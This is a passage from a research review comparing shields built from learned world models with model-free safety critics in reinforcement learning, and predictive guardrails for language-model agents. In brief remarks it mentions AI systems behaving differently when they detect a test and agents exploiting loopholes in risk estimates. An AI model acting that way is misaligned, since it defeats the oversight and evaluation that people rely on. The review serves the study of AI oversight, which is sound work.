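Mini Pacman has far more states than the other worlds. The agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food while a ghost moves around the maze, partly at random. With the learned model, the ghost caught the agent in only 1.6% of episodes, but the agent collected the food in only about 6%. With the critic, the agent collected the food in about 91% of episodes, but the ghost caught it in 10.6%, more than ten times the permitted 1%. The agent with the true probabilities almost always collected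 the food, and the ghost caught it in only 0.3% of episodes, so the task doesn't require a trade-off between food and safety.

Goodall and Belardinelli attribute shortfalls in larger worlds to problems with estimation or exploration. Their algorithm may also have prolonged the agent's early caution. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy learns a value of zero for it, so the agent may stop proposing actions that a better model would later allow.

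The agent was safer with the learned model in four of the nine tasks and with the critic in four, and the two tied in Bridge Crossing. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. Safety differed by more than twice the standard error only in the three tasks in the table besides Bridge Crossing. In all three, the agent with the learned model was safer and earned less reward.

That pattern suggests that the learned model made the agent more cautious, not that it estimated risk more accurately. In Media Streaming, the critic's results were closer than the learned model's to those with the true probabilities. In the other two tasks, the agent achieved both high safety and high reward when it used the true probabilities. It achieved most of that safety with the learned model and most of that reward with the critic.

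The paper gives two safety limits for Colour Bomb V2, a slippery grid with three alternative safety rules: 0.99 in the results tables and 0.975 in the task description. With 0.99, the critic and the learned model each met the limits in five of the nine tasks. With 0.975, the critic met them in eight and the learned model in six.

Some of the tasks are also weak tests of safety methods. In Bridge Crossing V2, where the agent must reach a goal without slipping into lava, Q-learning with no safety mechanism scored 0.986 for both safety and return. The shield with the learned model scored 0.985 for safety but only 0.68 for return. In Mini Pacman, a Lagrangian method without a shield matched the critic's safety of 0.894 and had a higher return, 0.981.

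The critic also benefited from a known automaton that tracks the safety rule. The agent reused each step to learn about every state of this automaton, as in Voloshin and colleagues' method. When Goodall and Belardinelli turned off this reuse in a Colour Bomb V2 task, the model-free agent learned slowly and its safety was low. A model-free agent without a known automaton could therefore do worse than these results suggest.

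### The computing cost of a model

At the speeds measured in Mini Pacman, a million steps of training would take about 6 minutes with the critic, 67 minutes if the agent solved the model's equations at each step, and 10 hours if it drew 10,000 rollouts at each step. In Media Streaming, with just 20 buffer levels, solving the equations only halved the speed, to 1,300 steps per second, but sampling rollouts reduced it to about 90.

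Most of this extra time comes from repeating the calculation while the model changes. When the agent has the true probabilities, it calculates every risk in advance and then runs as fast as the model-free version. Sampling also adds proportionally less time when the rest of the agent is already slow. On Atari games, the version of the shield that uses a neural world model takes about twice as long to train as DreamerV3 without a shield.

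A physical robot that makes ten decisions a second could run even the slowest of these checks on similar hardware, and the accidents it needs to learn from are likely to cost more than the computing. In a fast simulator, accidents do no damage, and the slower checks can take up most of the training time.

### Shields from models learned during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by updating the model and shield only once every 1,000 episodes. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but has to learn their probabilities. It learns the task by Q-learning. After training, the researchers calculate the final policy's risk with PRISM, a program that solves reachability equations, instead of estimating it from a limited number of test runs.

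By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. The shield uses an interval model and assumes the worst case. The table gives the final risk, with the average reward in brackets, for three lookahead lengths. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs.

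| Task | 25 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.3% (14.9) | 8.3% (14.9) | 8.3% (14.9) |
| Antlion | 4.2% (5.7) | 4.4% (5.3) | 3.1% (5.3) |
| Sinkholes | 3.7% (56.3) | 3.7% (57.1) | 3.6% (57.2) |
| Crossroads | 40.1% (9.6) | 0.0% (5.1) | 0.0% (5.1) |
| Gravity | 21.5% (22.2) | 4.0% (8.3) | 1.5% (1.2) |

With the default lookahead, the final risk was below 5% in every task except Aircraft, where the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so a longer lookahead makes no difference.

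In Crossroads, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, a safe one and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With lookaheads of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and had an accident in 40.1% of runs. Most of the danger must lie near the end of that road, because if it were spread evenly, a 75-step lookahead would show a risk of about 32%.

The Gravity task rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Brorholt and colleagues compared their learned model with two baselines. The first, Q-learning without a shield, earned a reward of 30.4 but crashed in 99.2% of runs, even though it was penalized for crashing. The second, a shield built from the true probabilities, gave a reward of 19.9 at a risk of 4.5%. The learned model gave about the same risk, 4.0%, but less than half the reward of the second baseline.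 As in Mini Pacman, using a learned model instead of the true probabilities mainly reduced reward, not safety.

These baselines don't include a safety critic. The unshielded agent learned from a single reward that included the penalty, so its crashes show the weakness of a fixed penalty, not of model-free risk estimates in general.

Brorholt and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the transition probabilities:

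- **A single estimate** for each transition, with nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome added to the counts. In a sample run on Antlion, where the agent must get past a predator, it rarely left the area around the start. The imaginary observations may explain this. If an action has two possible outcomes and the bad one has occurred once in 100 tries, the estimate is 10/118, or about 8.5%.
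- **Intervals with a PAC guarantee**, which need more data to become narrow. In some cases they remained too wide for the shield to find actions that met the 5% limit.
- **Intervals without a guarantee**, which become narrow sooner. These are the default and produced the results in the table.

The shield can also assume the best case within each interval instead of the worst. This lets the agent explore more and doesn't always make the final policy more dangerous. In Aircraft, the worst-case shield could be riskier than the best-case one. The agent found an imperfect route early and visited it often, so the intervals for that route became narrow. Routes it had hardly tried had wide intervals and looked worse, even if they were safer. A shield that penalises uncertainty can therefore keep an agent on a familiar but dangerous route.

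To get better data, the agent takes a random action on 5% of its training steps, whether or not the shield allows it. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these actions to ones the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in Antlion and Gravity. An agent that learns its model while it works may have to take some actions that its current model rates as too risky.

Frequent updates weren't always better either, and no interval was best in every task. In Gravity, updating every 250 episodes gave no risk but a reward of −2.3, while updating every 2,000 episodes gave a risk of 8.2% and a reward of 12.9.

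### Tests with neural networks

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested the world-model version of their shield on the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers. The first safety rule requires the submarine to avoid enemies, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

The comparison included two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). PPO-Lagrangian applies the Lagrangian method to PPO, a policy-learning algorithm, and CPO restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within a limit. The table gives the game score and then the number of violations per 10,000 steps, averaged over five training runs.

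| Method | World model | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety method | Yes | 2,440, 5.3 | 2,440, 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | Yes | 706, 9.8 | 580, 1.9 |
| Earlier shield (2023) | Yes | 2,350, 4.2 | 2,480, 2.0 |
| Newer shield | Yes | 3,140, 4.4 | 2,700, 2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 506, 25.6 | 80, 16.8 |
| CPO | No | 543, 23.9 | 342, 22.0 |

Under the first rule, the newer shield had almost six times fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, but DreamerV3 without any safety method had nearly five times fewer. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this rule closely matches good play, so an agent that learns the game well will mostly obey it. The difference between the newer shield and plain DreamerV3 is small enough to be due to chance, so most of the shield's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian probably comes from DreamerV3's greater skill at the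 game.

The second rule is a better test because following it does less to raise an agent's score. Plain DreamerV3 broke it about as often as PPO-Lagrangian did, and adding the newer shield reduced DreamerV3's violations by a factor of seven. Adding a Lagrangian penalty instead reduced them slightly more, but the agent lost most of its score. A world model alone therefore did not make the agent safer, but the agents that combined a world model with a safety method were much safer than either model-free agent.

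In Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks with hazards, a world model also wasn't enough to make an agent safe. Plain DreamerV3 violated the safety rule on 5.6% to 18.8% of steps in the three tasks. The newer shield reduced this to between 0.4% and 2.1%, but the return fell by about a fifth in one task and by more than half in the other two. These tests had no model-free baseline.

### What else differs between the methods

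The two most similar methods tested in *Seaquest* are DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty and PPO-Lagrangian. Both limit the expected cost, and they had the same cost limit. DreamerV3, which uses a world model, had fewer violations under both rules (9.8 against 25.6 under one, and 1.9 against 16.8 under the other).

DreamerV3 and PPO differ in more than the use of a model. DreamerV3 keeps a running summary of past images, which should help with the second rule because a single image doesn't show how long ago the submarine picked up a diver. It also stores up to a million steps and trains on them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards its experience after each round of updates. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, note that methods like PPO-Lagrangian need more experience than model-free methods that reuse old data. Any advantage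 DreamerV3 has over PPO may therefore come partly from reusing stored experience. The *Seaquest* tests didn't include a model-free agent that reuses its data.

They also didn't include PPO without a safety method. Its violation rate would show how much the penalty helped the model-free agent, and whether that agent had a higher violation rate to begin with because it played badly.

Another problem with comparing shields and Lagrangian methods is that they don't aim for the same level of safety. In *Seaquest*, the Lagrangian agents had a limit of one violation per episode, while the shield blocked any action with an estimated risk above 0.01 over the next 30 or 50 steps. An agent may have fewer violations just because its limit is stricter.

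The design of the shield can matter as much as the source of its estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with an earlier one, ProbShield, and gave both the true transition probabilities. ProbShield divides the risk budget among the possible next states, which makes the agent's choice at each step more complicated. The agent with ProbShield earned −26.0 in Media Streaming, compared with −21.4 for the agent with their shield, and 19.0 in Colour Bomb V2 with the third rule, compared with 26.3. The gap in Media Streaming is several times as large as the gap between the learned model and the critic in that task, and the gap in Colour Bomb V2 is about twice as large. The learning algorithm may explain part of these gaps, since the agent with ProbShield used PPO instead of Q-learning.

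Many recent systems also combine the two approaches so closely that a good score doesn't show which one was responsible. Latyshev and colleagues' agent plans with a world model and judges each plan by the predicted costs over a few steps plus a learned estimate of all later costs. It carries out the planned action only if learned critics rate it at least as good as the policy's own action on both reward and cost, and otherwise follows the policy. The researchers report almost no violations in simulated robot tasks and better results than their baselines, but the agent depends on critics both to make a plan and to decide whether to use it.

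Researchers also measure safety at different times. Latyshev and colleagues record both the cost of test episodes and the average cost per step throughout training. Brorholt and colleagues' exact risks apply only to the finished policy, and Goodall and Belardinelli's safety figures for the small worlds cover the end of training. A method can have many accidents early on and still produce a safe final policy, so the same methods can rank differently depending on when safety is measured.

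A cleaner experiment would compare ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with MBPPOL, an earlier method that Latyshev and colleagues describe. MBPPOL trains a PPO-Lagrangian agent on rollouts from an ensemble of world models. Given the same number of real steps and the same cost limit, the two methods would share a learning algorithm and differ mainly in the source of their data. The comparison would show whether a model reduces the real experience an agent needs to become safe, but not whether the model predicts the risk of a particular action more accurately than a critic does.

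## Risk prediction for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions such as sending an email, filing a report or moving a household robot's arm. A guardrail can estimate the risk of each proposed action and block those that are too risky, as a shield does. It can judge an action directly, much like a safety critic, by giving a language model the situation, the action and the safety rules and asking whether a violation will follow. It can also have the model predict what will happen step by step and then judge the predicted events. This resembles a rollout, and its errors can build up in the same way.

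A language model's risk judgement only partly resembles a safety critic's estimate. A safety critic is trained to predict a probability from the outcomes of a particular policy. A language model's judgement may come only from general training and a prompt, so a score of 0.3 needn't mean that harm follows in 30% of cases. However, a critic trained only on safe experience has no evidence of danger, whereas a language model's training text usually includes descriptions of hazards such as kitchen fires. The same network can also produce both model-based and model-free estimates, so the distinction depends on what designers ask it to compute, not on what it stores.

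### A test of predictive guardrails

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such guardrails on two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks with hazards, such as cleaning an electric fan. Four language models acted as agents under three conditions:

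- **None:** the agent had no outside predictions.
- **Optional:** the agent could consult a predictor and was free to ignore it.
- **Mandatory:** a guard checked proposed actions, blocked those it rated too risky and asked for a revision.

By default, the predictor was the same language model as the agent. It judged actions directly, describing the next consequence and summarising later risks. Each cell below gives the results for none, optional and mandatory, in that order. The workflow figures are scores out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

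| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

Overall, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, more use of predictions didn't steadily improve safety. But mandatory checks raised workflow safety for all four agents. They also raised it by 2.7 and 3.7 points when the researchers paired the Qwen agent with two other predictors. However, the checks lowered task completion for three of the four agents and required far more computation, with the models processing 6.3 times as much text per workflow and 3.2 times as much per household task.

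The household results are less clear. Gemini improved by 12.6 points and GLM got worse by 7.1, while the other two changed little. Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower, so predictions can't have caused the drop.

Agents consulted the optional predictor in 25% to 47% of workflow runs, depending on the model, and in at most 16% of household runs. In workflow runs, they changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%.

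### Direct against step-by-step prediction

A separate test on recorded runs compared the two kinds of prediction, using seven language models as predictors. (The paper's abstract mentions seven policy models, but the experiments have four agents and seven predictors.) Each predictor predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The furthest action predicted was the sixth in the workflows and the third in the household tasks. Predictors received either the full rules for the task or rules extracted from a set of training examples. In the household tasks, some received only general safety advice.

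Neither direct judgement nor step-by-step prediction was consistently better. With the full workflow rules, Qwen3.5-27B did better with direct judgement at the first action. At the sixth, step-by-step prediction was more accurate overall, but direct judgement caught more of the risky actions. Several predictors missed many more risks at later actions than at the first, even when their overall accuracy hardly fell, which can happen when most actions are safe.

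These predictions differ from a reach probability because each label covers a single action. Suppose an agent publishes private data with its third action and sends a harmless message with its fourth. The correct label for the fourth action is "safe", although the probability of a violation within four actions is 1. The predictor must also predict what the agent will do, but it is scored against only one recorded continuation. If 30% of possible continuations contain a violation at a given step, the best yes-or-no answer is "safe", which will be scored as wrong 30% of the time.

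Because the live tests used only direct judgement, the study doesn't show whether step-by-step prediction would make agents safer.

### How agents use a prediction

Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text to test whether agents used the content of predictions. The Qwen agent's workflow safety rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as a sign that safety gains needn't come from using valid predictions. However, they left the predictor's risk judgement in place, so the guard could still block risky actions. Blocking probably produced most of the safety gain, while the original explanations helped the agent find an acceptable alternative.

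When the researchers also reversed the risk judgement, the safety score was 90.1 but the completion score was only 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

In another experiment, each proposed action was first run in a separate copy of the environment to observe the result, which removes most of the prediction error for the next step. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its task completion improved slightly. Qwen and GLM were about as safe as with ordinary predictions. Even an accurate check of one action can't prevent a violation that arises from later actions.

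One household run shows why a risk score may not be a probability. The agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, which was impossible in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, although the strip was still live. The guard allowed the action because the score was below its limit of 0.7, though few people would knowingly accept a 45% chance of an electrical accident to fill a mug. The run failed its safety check.

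### A small model learned from the agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with a method much closer to the reach-probability calculation. A designer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The system counts how often each state follows another in 30 recorded runs per task and adds one imaginary observation of each transition that the designer considers possible. It then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

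The household tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Response | Acts when probability of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at the 0.5 threshold. They may have helped more than the optional predictions in Zhao and colleagues' tests partly because the agent received them without having to ask. The system calculates the probabilities in advance, and looking one up adds less than 50 milliseconds to a decision.

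The model describes how states change under this particular agent, with no separate entries for actions, so its estimates depend on the agent's policy, as a critic's do. The estimates could become outdated if the agent used a different language model, or even if the warnings changed its behavior. The yes-or-no facts must also include everything that affects the danger.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than 30, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. In separate driving tests, which didn't use a language model, a threshold of 0.7 caused false alarms in every safe scenario. The probabilities were useful for triggering warnings, but there is little evidence that they were calibrated. The experiments also didn't compare the learned model with a guardrail that judged the same states directly,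 so they don't show that the learned model was better.

### The case for an explicit world model

For highly capable AI, some researchers want a safety guarantee that doesn't rest on test results alone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such a guarantee requires three components: a world model that describes the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

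They first argue that testing isn't enough. Testers can miss a failure, conditions can change after deployment, and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof about outputs alone isn't enough either. It can show that a medical system never recommends more than a certain dose, but predicting whether that dose harms a patient requires a model of the patient's body.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data, like the neural world models in the Atari experiments, ranks just above having no model. Higher levels include models fully audited by experts and models formally verified against the laws of physics.

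Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in response to the objection that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The argument therefore works best for short tasks, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

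Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI needs good predictions only for the plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover every way that plan could cause harm. A model that is accurate enough may also be too complicated for people to check. They accept that this trade-off may arise when a model has to predict human behaviour. They suggest that the model could list a range of possible human responses and that the verifier could require an action to be safe under all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the verifier would reject many harmless actions if the range were wide.

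Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be adequate. They also mention extracting a readable policy from the AI and proving that it is safe, which needs no separate world model. They expect the world model to be simpler than the policy in many cases, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

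### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how a guardrail could allow for uncertainty about the model. They consider a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe. In a fully observed environment, a theory can be a transition model. Each theory starts with a prior weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The resulting posterior weights add up to 1.

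To bound the risk of a proposed action, the guardrail would do the following:

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm under each remaining theory and take the highest.

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

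P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over the remaining theories τ of P(harm | τ)

for every action at every time. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory generated the data, so its weight is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. It therefore stays above α, which is enough to pass step 2.

Suppose there are three theories with equal priors.

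| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The weighted average risk is about 0.026, so a guardrail that compared the average with a limit of 0.05 would allow the action. With δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Theory C then stays on the list, the bound is 0.4, and the guardrail blocks the action. This prevents a serious risk if C is right, but it blocks an action with a risk of only 0.001 if A is right.

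The bound becomes more conservative as the list of theories grows, because the true theory's prior shrinks. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game with 1,024 equally likely settings, in which the agent chose among ten options and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With δ at 0.05, α would have to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Moderate values of α gave results similar to using the average risk. With values close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

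The proof does not require a theory to describe how the world moves from one state to the next. A theory could predict only whether harm follows each action, as a safety critic does. But such theories could gain or lose weight only through records of harm or its absence, which provide little evidence about a rare danger. A theory that also predicts ordinary events can gain or lose weight long before an accident, which is one reason to use an explicit model.

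The objection that no adequate model is available also applies here, because the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. If it is missing and the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the weights can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can fit nearly all the data and still be wrong about a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the world. They leave that problem open, along with how to calculate the weights efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

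Bengio and other researchers have since worked on Scientist AI, a design in which a trained Predictor estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions once people use them, so that it has no incentive to steer events. The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the bound is small only if training noise does little to favour dangerous Predictors. The paper gives an argument for this condition. It also considers only harms that would require many errors, or very large errors, in the risk estimates. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.
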